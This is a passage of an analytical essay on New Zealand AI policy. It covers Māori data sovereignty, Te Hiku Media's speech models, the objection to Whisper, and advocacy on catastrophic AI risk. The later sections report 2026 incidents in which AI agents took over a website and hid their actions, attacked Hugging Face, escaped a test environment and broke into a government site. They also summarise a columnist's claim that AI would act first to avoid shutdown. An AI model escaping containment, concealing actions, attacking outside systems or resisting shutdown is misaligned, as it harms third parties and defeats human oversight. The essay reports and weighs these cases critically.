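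The principle of whanaungatanga departs furthest from existing law. The Privacy Act protects identifiable individuals, but Te Mana Raraunga holds that collective rights will sometimes prevail over individual ones. Someone might want this for genetic data, for example, because a person who shares their genome also reveals something about their relatives. But the principles do not specify in which contexts the group prevails, or who decides when a speaker consents but the community does not.

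Official guidance has adopted some of this language. data.govt.nz's *Māori data and AI guidance for business* advises firms to be able to explain how and why their AI used Māori data. It defines Māori data sovereignty as the right of Māori to collect and own their data and choose who uses it. That is a strong definition for a government website, given that no statute gives Māori such a right.

### The governance model and its AI successor

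Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, dates from 2019. Its governance model came from a formal agreement between the iwi leaders and Stats NZ, and from workshops in 2020 that included senior officials from 16 agencies. Māori participants in those workshops wanted far more than voluntary principles and did not want another advisory committee.

Kukutai and colleagues compare the result to a double-hulled canoe. One hull is the data the government already holds, which Māori and the Crown would govern together. The other is a separate system outside the public sector, in which iwi and *hapū* (subtribes) would hold their own data. The model has eight pillars for agencies to work on: skills and workforce, infrastructure, collection, protection, access and return, use and reuse, quality, and classification. Classification supports the other seven, because an agency cannot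 give sensitive Māori data special care until it has identified that data.

Authority would be divided roughly as follows:

- Iwi and hapū would decide about their own data.
- Māori and the Crown would decide together on government data infrastructure that affects Māori data, including whether to shut down a harmful system.
- A Chief Māori Data Steward, with standing and resources equal to those of the Government Chief Data Steward, could monitor agencies and hold them to account for misuse. The Steward could also set expectations for private companies, including multinationals.
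- Agencies would apply the model to their own work and to what they buy, such as cloud services and facial recognition.

Some of this could happen without a new Act. Under the Public Service Act 2020, an official who leads an area of work across government can set standards with a minister's approval, and chief executives must implement them. When the model came out, the government had used this power to set standards for matters including how agencies record names and dates of birth. A standard on Māori data would be binding, unlike the Algorithm Charter. Kukutai and colleagues also suggest a Māori privacy code and, in the long run, a dedicated statute.

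Kukutai and colleagues point to Te Whata, a data platform for more than 100 iwi and related groups, as an example of what Māori control can achieve. During the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, iwi used its figures for very small areas to choose the streets where they would concentrate their efforts. Kukutai and colleagues do not estimate how many more people got vaccinated as a result, but a local organisation would probably make better use of those figures than an office in Wellington.

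Public bodies have adopted Māori data governance piecemeal. The foreign ministry (MFAT) has its own *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024), with a governance group and a roadmap. Te Papa, the national museum, recognises Māori data governance in its *AI Governance Policy* (2025) as a requirement of its existing principles.

Te Kāhui Raraunga added a framework for AI in October 2025. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the framework asks agencies to monitor systems regularly for bias, make clear who is accountable, be open about their algorithms, and keep the ability to change or leave a system that turns out to be prejudiced. In practice, the ability to leave depends on an agency's contracts. An agency that has moved all its case files into one supplier's product may not be able to afford to leave.

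The framework also recommends an AI policy for the whole of government, an independent monitoring body and a public register of algorithms. The register and the monitoring body also appear in Taylor Fry's review of the Charter and in the Greens' plan. Unlike both, the framework calls for Māori leadership within AI governance, so that Māori would help make the rules as well as benefit from them.

### What Māori asked of the Algorithm Charter

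The framework calls for an overhaul of the Charter, and many of the reasons date from the Charter's drafting. In its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter*, Te Mana Raraunga said that a charter was the wrong instrument and that Māori needed regulation with accountability and redress. It also objected that the draft assumed algorithms were inevitable and useful without offering evidence that they were useful to Māori.

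The submission's best point was that transparency, which took up much of the draft, lets people find out how an agency used their data but gives them no power to refuse. An agency can explain exactly what it did and still have done something those people find unacceptable.

| What Te Mana Raraunga asked for | What the final Charter did |
|---|---|
| Regulation, with independent oversight | Stayed voluntary, with agencies rating their own risks |
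| A direct reference to the Treaty | Added one, to the Treaty's principles |
| A clear meaning for "embed a te ao Māori perspective" | Kept the phrase and did not define it |
| Communities in governance and decisions | Promised to engage and consult them |
| A route to redress when bias appears | Promised a way to challenge or appeal decisions, which each agency designs |
| Consent as the preferred basis for using data | Did not include it |
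| Regular reports on how algorithms affect Māori | Did not include them |

Officials accepted changes to the wording but declined nearly everything that would have moved power out of agencies. The network had predicted that the undefined phrase would cause trouble, and Taylor Fry later found that many agencies did not know what partnership meant in practice.

The later impact assessment toolkit did not fully fix this problem. It has questions on partnership with Māori, but Johniel Bocacao noticed that it does not acknowledge any Māori data experts for feedback on the draft. Bocacao wants Te Kāhui Raraunga's AI framework to inform the whole toolkit. For example, the question about where an agency stores data covers which country's law applies, and could also cover whether iwi want the data back in New Zealand.

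### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in Kaitaia in the far north, is an example of Māori authority over an AI system. It began in 1990 and belongs collectively to five local iwi. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. Big technology companies saw no money in the Māori language at that stage, according to Mahelona's *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), so Te Hiku built its own software.

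A speech recognition model learns from recordings paired with accurate transcripts. Te Hiku's staff explained the project to elders, won their support and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. The elders' voices mattered most because the archive was full of voices like theirs. But the model needed far more speech, including from children and people still learning the language, so Te Hiku then ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which came to more than 300 hours of speech, as NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes.

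Engineers judge such a model mainly by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The team also switched to a newer kind of neural network, so the extra data does not explain the whole improvement. *Māori text-to-speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) gives the system's accuracy as 92% for te reo Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

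Leoni and colleagues, who work at Te Hiku, also describe a case in which the error rate was misleading. The model had been losing text whenever a second person began to speak. The team built a one-hour test from radio news items and trained the model on more examples of changing speakers, and the error rate fell. But language specialists who read the transcripts found that the new version sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so the word sounds like "hakamua", but earlier versions had spelled it correctly.

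The new model had a lower error rate, but the specialists refused to release it because it failed the communities that owned it. The engineers suspected that the spelling problems came from 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, since an "h" sound in English is nearly always written with the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switches between Māori and English. This fixed the spelling and lowered the error rate further.

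This is good evidence for a modest version of the claim about authority. Fluent speakers caught a fault that the standard measure did not show, and they could act on it because Te Hiku gives them a veto over release. A foreign company could also hire fluent speakers, but it would have less reason to let two or three of them delay a product over one region's pronunciation.

Even after data is released, the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the principle of guardianship, allows people to use it only for the benefit of Māori. Te Hiku accepts similar limits on data it borrows. When RNZ gave it access to Māori recordings, the terms listed in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) ruled out making money from that access or reusing the recordings in ways the parties had not agreed to.

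The licence works well between organisations that know and trust each other. It is less clear how the licence would apply to an Auckland start-up that wanted to sell dictation software to Māori health clinics, because the sales would benefit both Māori and the start-up's shareholders. Te Hiku controls its data and decides what to release, but it still relies on foreign tools. It built its first model on software from Mozilla, an American non-profit, and later moved to software from the American chipmaker NVIDIA.

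### The objection to Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. That was about 0.2% of Whisper's training data, but more than three times what Te Hiku had started with.

Te Hiku's team responded in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where OpenAI had found the recordings and who had given it access (quoted in Willison, 2023). They also asked who had given OpenAI the right to build something from the recordings and release it as open source. Open release, which developers usually regard as generous, makes matters worse for a community that wants to control how others use its language, because anyone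 can now build on the model and nobody can withdraw it.

They also complained about quality. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told the NZ Herald (2024) that global companies involve no proficient Māori speakers in making their tools. He wants people to judge the tools by Māori standards instead of a benchmark designed for every language. In remarks published by Scoop, he said that purposefully harming a language is sometimes worse than doing nothing. He has a point where speakers are few, since learners may pick up a model's mistakes with no one nearby to correct them. But someone learning te reo far from fluent speakers might still prefer a mediocre free tool to none, and Whisper's defenders could reply that the choice should belong to the learner. The experts Chandran cites also accept that such technology can help revive a language.

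### Data already in foreign models

In the Whisper dispute, a user called mmitchell posted *Māori language governance & removal* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The post proposed that Whisper's makers consult Māori about their data, then retrain the model without te reo and release it again. Someone replied that the post was attached to an English-only version and directed mmitchell to the multilingual one.

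Retraining would produce a new model that had never learned from the recordings, but copies of the old one would remain on people's computers. New Zealand also has no obvious way to make an American company pay for retraining. Kukutai and colleagues accept that governments have struggled to exercise jurisdiction over the big technology firms. By 2026 the problem had spread well beyond Whisper, as large chatbots were answering questions in te reo, and not always truthfully.

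Te Kāhui Raraunga has therefore concentrated on data that foreign firms do not yet have. In May 2026 it launched Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network for iwi, hapū and other Māori organisations. RNZ (2026) reported that the network encrypts data in transit and in storage, and that only the group that supplied the data holds the decryption keys. Erena Mikaere, the project's principal advisor, argues that AI is built on data, so "without data governance, there is no AI governance". The network could protect unpublished recordings and genealogies well, but it cannot protect material that is already public, such as a radio interview that has been on YouTube for ten years.

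The Crown could also use its purchasing to influence suppliers. The model covers AI that agencies buy, so officials could ask suppliers whether they had trained on Māori data and on what terms, and favour those with satisfactory answers. This would work better with a local software firm than with Microsoft, because an agency needs Microsoft more than Microsoft needs the contract.

### Who speaks for Māori

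Any rule that requires Māori consent needs someone who can give it. Te Mana Raraunga is an unelected network of more than 100 professionals. Te Kāhui Raraunga answers to iwi leaders, but many decisions about land and custom belong to hapū, and some hapū, such as Ngāti Tiipa, have been working on their own data sovereignty for years. Under the model, anyone who identifies as Māori counts as Māori, including people with little connection to any iwi.

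Māori experts also disagree with one another. Karaitiana Taiuru, the adviser who thought the national strategy treated Māori fairly, has criticised Te Hiku's campaign against companies that collect Māori speech. On his blog, Taiuru called Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in the digital colonisation of their own language, citing an online dictionary that charges its users. He added that no one had spoken out until a Māori business felt threatened. His criticism suggests that Māori control alone would not settle who profits or who gets access, though it does not defend what foreign firms do.

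Advocates reply that they never proposed a single Māori voice, and that iwi and hapū would each decide about their own data. Te Pā Tūwatawata follows this pattern by leaving the keys with whoever supplied the material. This answers the objection well for an archive with a known source, but less well for national datasets. Health records cover people from every iwi and from none, and a decision to train an AI model on them has to be the same for everyone in the dataset. For such datasets, the governance model relies on a Chief Māori Data Steward or a new statutory body, which again raises the question of who appoints the Steward.

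### Cost and separate authority

Māori control over data and AI is expensive to do properly. Mahelona said that Te Hiku had received $15 million in funding by 2022 and that a Treaty claim over 4G radio spectrum had paid for its speech recognition research. Few iwi have had a similar windfall. When the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan wanted to host a Māori voice model under its community's control, a Wellington company donated the hosting and computing power for one year. Canada gave its First Nations information centre CA$73 million in 2020 to develop and carry out a national data strategy.

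Kukutai and colleagues reply that New Zealand already spends heavily on data about Māori, but has so far invested only in the government's side. They have not estimated the cost of the alternative, which even a sympathetic finance minister would want to know. They argue for funding partly on grounds of fairness, because Māori appear in more government datasets than other people do and get less use out of them.

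Supporters of the more fundamental, political objection hold that public authority should come from all voters equally and that the government should treat people according to need, whatever their ancestry. They therefore believe that a Steward who answered to Māori should not have power over public agencies or companies that serve everyone. The National-led government acted on this view when it abolished the Māori Health Authority in 2024. A year earlier, the governance model had named that authority as an example of the kind of statutory body that might oversee Māori data.

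Advocates answer that the Treaty is an agreement between two parties, and that one of them cannot cancel the other's authority by outvoting it. They can cite the government's Cabinet Manual, which accepts that autonomous Māori institutions sometimes have a role within the wider constitutional system. They also say opponents exaggerate what advocates want. Under the model, non-Māori could still use Māori data, but the conditions would be explicit. Kirikowhai Mikaere of Te Kāhui Raraunga told RNZ that the aim was "distinction" in a global market, not restriction, and that New Zealand could become known for ethical AI.

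The commercial argument may appeal to people who are unmoved by the constitutional one, but it is weaker. Mikaere did not name any customers who would pay more for ethical AI, and the Treaty claim does not depend on whether such customers exist. The disagreement is about where public authority comes from, which no study of AI can resolve. Advocates of a dedicated statute recognise that it would need cross-party support, and the parties that abolished the health authority hold half the seats after the 2026 election.

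### Where this meets concern about catastrophe

People who worry about AI catastrophe and advocates of Māori data sovereignty are both wary of a few foreign companies building systems that everyone comes to depend on, and both want somebody outside those companies to be able to say no. Te Kāhui Raraunga's demand that agencies keep the ability to leave a system resembles, on a small scale, the demand that people keep the ability to shut down a powerful AI. Erena Mikaere also called the pace of AI development "really scary".

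Most of the harms they describe do not require an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist who signed the 2025 open letter, told the Science Media Centre that he feared deepfakes of Māori leaders, invented histories of the Treaty, and biased decisions by developers who do not understand how tribes reach agreement.

Data sovereignty and AI safety also need different remedies. If OpenAI removed every hour of te reo from its training data, or obtained consent for all of it, its most capable model would be about as likely as before to help with a biological attack, because that ability does not come from te reo recordings. Mahelona and colleagues would still want to know who had given a laboratory the recordings even if it proved that its model was safe.

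The two groups come closest in practice on the open release of models. Te Hiku objects to it because a community loses control of its language, while many people concerned with catastrophe object because no one can recall a dangerous model once it is released. Both could support a rule requiring developers to get outside permission before publishing a model for anyone to download. They would probably disagree about who should grant that permission, since a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities would have no particular reason to ask an iwi.

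## The case for preparing for AI catastrophe and who makes it

New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson were asking the government to prepare for an AI catastrophe years before ChatGPT was released. Boyd owns a research company and has a doctorate in philosophy, and Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago. In a 2017 article, they sorted the dangers of AI into four groups: bias and injustice, upheaval at work, AI's influence over the media, and threats to security and human survival.

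Boyd and Wilson soon returned to the subject in *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They found that officials had started on the more everyday problems. For instance, Stats NZ had drafted the Algorithm Charter, and the Productivity Commission was studying automation. But Boyd and Wilson identified six larger risks that no policy seemed to deal with adequately.

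### Six risks without a policy

- Democracy decays. Deepfakes, machine-written text and targeted messages leave voters unable to tell who is speaking or what is true.
- Surveillance turns into totalitarianism. When cameras and apps record everyone, people stop voicing dissent and find it harder to organise against an employer or a government.
- Autonomous weapons or cyberattacks cause mass destruction.
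- AI makes another danger worse, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with human-level ability across tasks, gives one country or company unbeatable power, or pursues goals that conflict with human wellbeing.
- Something happens that nobody has thought of.

In 2010 trading algorithms wiped 9% off a leading index of American shares within half an hour. Boyd and Wilson feared a similar accident in a swarm of armed drones. They also repeated the governance researcher Allan Dafoe's warning that AI could upset nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear submarines can retaliate after almost any attack because its enemy doesn't know where they are. If AI could find them from satellite images and ocean sensors, the enemy might decide it was safe to strike first.

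They were cautious about AGI, writing that concerns about it were "not particularly pressing now", although they cited a survey in which experts put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%. They asked policymakers to agree at least on when they would start thinking about AGI, and on what signals would make them start sooner. This advice was easy to follow and has proved sound. A government that had drawn up such a list of signals in 2020 would probably have included AI agents breaking out of a company's tests and attacking other firms, which happened in 2026.

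The list is so broad that the argument does not depend on any one scenario. Somebody who finds AGI far-fetched may still worry about engineered viruses. But the first two risks are equally a concern of the campaign against present harms, and officials responsible for everything from deepfakes to nuclear submarines would struggle to know where to begin. Boyd and Wilson's answer was to rank the risks and concentrate on the worst.

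### The proposed unit

Boyd and Wilson wanted a dedicated government unit to do the ranking. They suggested placing it in the prime minister's department, the foreign ministry or MBIE. The unit would need some independence and a mixed staff of AI engineers, biotechnologists, historians, social scientists and ethicists. It would summarise research from overseas institutes for ministers, watch for signs that a scenario was coming true, and run table-top exercises, in which officials act out a crisis to find gaps in the law. It would also advise New Zealand's diplomats, since most of these dangers need an international response.

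They proposed spending about 0.01% of GDP, or $25 million in the first year, on AI and other catastrophic risks together. That is more than half the cost of the new Government Digital Delivery Agency, which is not trivial for a unit that would at first only do analysis.

Boyd and Wilson justify the money by arguing that how urgently a government should act on a risk depends on how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how far action can reduce it. Suppose AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 50,000 New Zealanders, about 1% of the population. That is an average of 50 deaths a year. If planning cut the toll by a tenth, it would save five lives a year, and a $25 million unit would cost $5 million per life saved. If the chance were instead 1 in 100,000, the cost would rise to $500 million per life saved, and a hospital could do far more good with the money.

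These numbers are invented, and Boyd and Wilson offered none of their own for AI. They thought the unit should estimate them as one of its first tasks. That is a fair reason to fund a year of analysis, but it does not show how much the government should spend after that. They also counted people who have not been born yet, because a disaster that ended civilisation would also deprive all later generations of their lives. A reader who gives future people much weight will accept a far smaller probability of disaster as grounds for action.

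Preparation can mean making a catastrophe less likely, which for frontier AI depends mostly on other countries, or coping with one that has already begun. Boyd and Wilson thought New Zealand might be unusually well placed to survive some disasters because it is a group of remote islands that grows plenty of food. Stored fuel and a plan for closing the border would help in an engineered pandemic, whether or not AI had helped someone make the virus. These measures would be much less useful against an AI system that was deliberately working against people.

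The government did not set up the unit. Boyd and Wilson, quoting Tom Barraclough of the Brainbox Institute, had complained that nobody in government was clearly responsible for anticipating such problems. Six years later, that was still broadly true. New Zealand diplomats took part in international talks on AI safety, as the two had urged. Labour and the Greens eventually chose the prime minister's department for their proposed AI offices, but gave them mostly domestic work. Boyd and Wilson went on to study how the country would feed itself after a nuclear war.

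### The survey of public opinion

In 2025 they offered evidence that voters agreed with them. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) summarises a survey of more than 1,000 New Zealanders that they published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. John Kerr, the lead researcher, also works in public health at Otago.

Two-thirds of respondents (66%) wanted the government to develop specific plans for catastrophic risks, and 60% wanted a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on those risks. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, depending on the question, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either majority.

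Support rose with age, education and income. Trust in scientists predicted support best, and political orientation, gender and ethnicity made no major difference. A government of the left or right could therefore act without offending many of its own voters. But people who mildly favour a plan may not change their vote over it, so a government could also do nothing at little political risk.

The survey is much weaker evidence about AI. Kerr and colleagues include runaway AI among the global catastrophic risks that concern them, but they give nuclear war and engineered pandemics as examples of what the plans would cover, and they report no separate figure for AI. A respondent who didn't take runaway AI seriously could easily have said yes because of COVID-19.

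A 2024 poll for the prime minister's department, cited by Kerr and colleagues, comes somewhat closer. It found overwhelming support for government responsibility in managing threats from emerging technologies. Victoria University of Wellington's *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk* (2023) cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of New Zealanders were nervous about AI, although only 35% understood where organisations were using it. People can be nervous about AI because of their jobs or privacy, so this figure does not measure how many fear a catastrophe. Given these polls, most New Zealanders would probably accept some planning for AI disasters, but hardly anyone has asked them directly.

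Kerr and colleagues suggest that people may be indifferent or opposed because they don't know how likely such events are, think nothing can be done, distrust the government or scientists, or have more immediate worries. They also suggest that iwi leaders, community representatives and politicians of different parties might persuade people whom scientists cannot. The researchers still recommended a dedicated agency, as they had in 2020, though they now thought New Zealand might share one with Australia. Official plans covered earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and severe space weather, and food production still depended on imported fuel.

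### The community in Christchurch

Boyd and Wilson made their case in journals. Much of the effort to organise supporters has come from AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AISANZ), a non-profit that builds the AI safety community in both countries. AISANZ described its New Zealand work in *Travel grants for New Zealand's inaugural AI Safety Conference*, a funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

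Emma Humphrey, who leads AISANZ's work in New Zealand, started a meetup in Christchurch on AI risk and ethics. AISANZ reports that in six months the meetup grew to more than 350 active members and held more than 25 events. Humphrey also held over 60 meetings with academics and policy specialists.

The figure of 350 needs some care because AISANZ gave it in an appeal for funds and did not define "active". The group's name could also attract people who care about bias or ethics but don't particularly fear extinction. Humphrey's own background is in present harms, and she won a £100,000 British innovation prize in 2023 for research on fairness in software that screens job applicants. The number of people in Christchurch who work mainly on catastrophic risk is probably a small fraction of 350.

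AISANZ has little money. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, has given it somewhat over 100,000 dollars for salaries and overheads across 18 months. Manifund does not specify whether these are US or New Zealand dollars, but either way the grant would pay for about one full-time worker. Michael Kerrison directs the organisation, and Humphrey was paid part-time to organise the conference.

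### The first national conference

A 2026 conference in Christchurch was the most ambitious New Zealand project of AI Safety Australia & New Zealand (AISANZ). The group's *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* advertised two days at an innovation centre, and an events listing of the same title from Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker gave the date as 12 July. The organisers wanted academics, officials, business leaders, journalists and teachers to attend, and a committee would review each application to keep out sales pitches.

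The first day would cover theory and the second practical projects. The programme included bioterrorism and the testing of AI models alongside productivity, education and bias detection. This breadth was sensible in a country with few specialists in catastrophic risk, because people could attend without believing that AI might kill everyone. For the same reason, attendance would be a poor measure of how many people share that fear.

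A ticket for both days cost $200, or $100 for academics and researchers, according to ChristchurchNZ's *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026*. AISANZ asked donors for a further US$5,000 (NZ$8,000) to bring in 16 people from other cities, at about NZ$500 each. Many of the academics and officials it invited had no conference budget, partly because of government cuts.

When AISANZ wrote the request, a month of ticket sales had brought in 13 attendees and $1,970. That was few compared with its 350 members, but a $200 weekend takes more commitment than a free meetup, and some academics were still waiting to hear about travel funding. AISANZ promised to hold the conference whatever happened and was covering $4,900 in costs itself. Without the grants, it expected the conference to be a "Christchurch-only" academic meetup.

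AISANZ hoped that a single weekend conference would create a national working group and bring forward the growth of AI safety work in New Zealand by one to two years. That is a lot to expect from NZ$8,000, and AISANZ offered no comparable event as evidence. But it did set targets that others could check, including two research papers shared between institutions, begun within six months, and a formal briefing on AI risk to a major body such as MBIE. It planned to survey participants six to twelve months after the July conference, so the results were not due until 2027.

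AISANZ also aimed to set up a new academic working group, either at Otago's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy or at Victoria University's Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence. It described the country's academics as working in silos, and hoped to move master's and doctoral students into AI safety jobs. Both universities already studied AI and public policy, but they lacked an organised group of researchers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

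The conference organisers included members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Its New Zealand branch held its first national summit in 2025, also in Christchurch. *EANZ Summit 2025 Retrospective* reports 70 participants, five speakers and an average score of 8.3 out of 10 for how likely people were to recommend it. The movement also works on problems such as global health, so many of the 70 may have had little to do with AI. Some may also belong to Humphrey's meetup, so adding the two figures together could count them twice.

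AISANZ thought it could move faster than the industry's AI Forum, which it saw as more interested in helping businesses use AI. The forum has some involvement in safety work. *AI in a Human World* (Newman, 2026), a slide presentation by the forum's executive director, lists contributions to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks. The same slides show staff from Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business on the forum's executive council. Their presence gives the forum access to people who understand frontier models, but makes it unlikely to lead a campaign to restrain those models.

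### September 2026

Catastrophic risk from AI became national news in September 2026, during the election campaign, because of events in the United States. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking developers to slow down. RNZ explained that he wanted independent evaluators to check safety, companies to coordinate their standards, and governments to cooperate across borders.

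New Zealand outlets had to explain all this quickly to readers who had mostly heard about AI as a tool for work. In *Should we really be worried about AI ending humankind?*, Gleason (2026) listed things that had already gone wrong. In May, about 1,200 agents running on OpenAI's models took over a German website and hid what they were doing. In July, some 700 OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own systems on outside organisations, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot escaped its test environment.

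The incidents involved four companies, so one laboratory's carelessness cannot explain them. They are good evidence that developers do not fully control their agents, which was a theoretical worry when Boyd and Wilson wrote, but weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. John Steidley, a researcher at the American non-profit Palisade Research, told RNZ that the Hugging Face attack had given people a chance to respond before anyone was severely harmed.

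Gleason also described "gradual disempowerment", a slower route to disaster. People let AI run food supplies, electricity, money and healthcare because it does the work well, until they can no longer manage without it. A failure or an attack could then be catastrophic, even if no one builds a weapon and the AI never becomes hostile. This scenario may fit New Zealand best, since the country already relies on foreign companies for its AI.

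The columnist Simon Wilson (2026) made a more dramatic case in *Why aren't our politicians worried about AI?* He argued that machines have begun to improve themselves, and that once they no longer need people to build or maintain them, they may decide that looking after humans is a waste of resources. He added that they will expect people to try to shut them down, so they will want to act first.

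The second step is the weak one, because a system that no longer needs people would not necessarily try to get rid of them unless they obstructed one of its goals. Boyd and Wilson addressed this gap in 2020 when they wrote that designers might specify a system's goals badly, and that avoiding this is technically difficult. Simon Wilson illustrated the speed of AI growth with the old story of rice grains that double on each square of a chessboard, but conceded that most experts do not expect AI to grow so steadily. He mistakenly gave the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack as 1,200, which is Gleason's figure for the attack on the German site.

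### What the experts said about slowing down

The Science Media Centre asked local academics whether the world could agree to slow AI development (Tribe, 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*). Andrew Lensen said he would "love to see" such an agreement but found it hard to imagine in the current political climate. He compared the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer because industry had a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals and could switch fairly cheaply, with the Paris Agreement, which failed to keep warming below 1.5°C.

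AI looks more like the second case. A company that decides not to train a stronger model has no harmless substitute to sell, and its rivals may train one anyway. Lensen thought the international AI summits since 2023 had been too much like the annual climate conferences, which had not led to systemic change.

Cassandra Mudgway, the Canterbury law lecturer, was slightly more hopeful. She told Mitchell that countries had limited nuclear technology when governments were just as competitive. But she did not want the conversation about AI safety to centre on frontier models, because sexual deepfakes already hurt women and girls. Kevin Shedlock, the Māori computer scientist, thought it was too late to turn back and that New Zealand should focus on laws and standards that help its own communities.

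In these answers, none of the three denied that AI could cause a catastrophe. They doubted that a pause was achievable, and Mudgway also doubted that it deserved most of the attention. Lensen wanted an AI institute to deal with all harms, "both existing and emerging or existential ones". In the statements that accompanied the open letter a year earlier, he had listed only present harms, so the events of 2026 seem to have widened what he thought a national body should do.

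### Does fear serve the AI companies?

Lensen also advised people to be "a bit sceptical" of technology billionaires who talk about extinction. He suspected they might be doing it for marketing and profit, and to keep out competitors.

Warnings of catastrophe could benefit the leading AI companies in several ways. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. A pause could also save these companies money while they kept their lead. Judge (2026) made both points about the calls for a pause in *AI firms' self-serving warnings*, a column on the New Zealand financial site interest.co.nz. Safety rules could help them too, because the rules cost money to follow and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford that more easily than a start-up.

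RNZ quoted overseas critics with related complaints. The writer Cory Doctorow accused AI companies of scaremongering to raise their share prices. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, called the talk of extinction a distraction from job losses and climate change. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy in Georgia, objected that such talk blames the machine and draws attention away from the people who run it.

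Suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it is a poor guide to whether the warnings are true, because a company can profit from an accurate warning. Commercial motives also don't explain some of the warnings well. Coxon had resigned, and he accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Boyd and Wilson had no model to sell when they made much the same case in 2020, although the AI Forum had paid Boyd for research and writing in 2019. The suspicion is more useful when a company proposes a specific rule, because people can then work out which firms would gain from it.

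Barraclough accepted Mueller's point about responsibility but remained worried. He told Manhire (2026), in *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle*, that somebody has "hit the enter key" before any AI agent goes astray. People chose the model, its resources, its safeguards and how to supervise it, and they should answer for those choices. But he thought the danger was clear without an elaborate theory. AI is very good at using computers, which would hardly matter in a society of farmers with hand tools, but computers run our hospitals, banks, cars and communications.

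### How politicians responded

During the 2023 election campaign, a commentary from Victoria University of Wellington called AI an elephant in the room that politicians seemed keen to ignore. By 2026 most parties had AI policies, but these were mainly about jobs, public services and data centres.

Both major parties had settled their positions before Amodei's essay appeared. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had described AI as "a massive opportunity" in interest.co.nz's *Unpacking AI*, and warned that being average or incremental with it would not be enough. Labour had launched its plan only days before the essay. Coxon's complaint about large technology companies was that they might kill everyone, while the New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) objected that they would take the profits and make the decisions.

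Barraclough attributed part of the problem to a lack of knowledge. He said some public servants were doing extraordinary things with AI, but he could not see the same understanding among senior officials or politicians, and he was "a little bit worried" that he could not name an MP who could keep up. Boyd and Wilson had listed a lack of technical expertise and a failure of imagination among five obstacles to dealing with catastrophic risks in New Zealand.

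The alarm did not produce a new consensus before the vote. Six parties had published commitments on AI by the time advance voting opened on 26 October. News Wire compared them and found that all six agreed on one thing, that new data centres should supply their own electricity.

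## Why catastrophic-risk advocacy is smaller than in Australia

On 10 November 2026, three days after New Zealand's election, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new AI safety regulator. Companies will have to report AI security breaches, and independent evaluators will examine frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Australian ministers already had a grievance with OpenAI. In June, one of its prototype models had broken into a section of a government health statistics site that held private files. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day.

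The breach helps explain the new regulator, but before the breach became known, Australia already had a government safety institute and a charity whose paid staff lobby on catastrophic risk, while New Zealand had neither. Australia also has about five times as many people, so its lead should be smaller per head.

### How big the gap is

Good Ancestors is a charity that lobbies the Australian government on catastrophic risks. It puts about 80% of its effort into AI and lists four staff in a fundraising appeal. The Gradient Institute, also a charity, helps organisations use AI responsibly and has studied what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. PauseAI Australia is a volunteer group that wants a pause in the development of the most dangerous systems. The Australian AI Safety Forum is a two-day meeting of researchers, officials and companies. It first met in 2024 and met again in July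 2026 with sponsorship from the federal industry department, according to Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026*.

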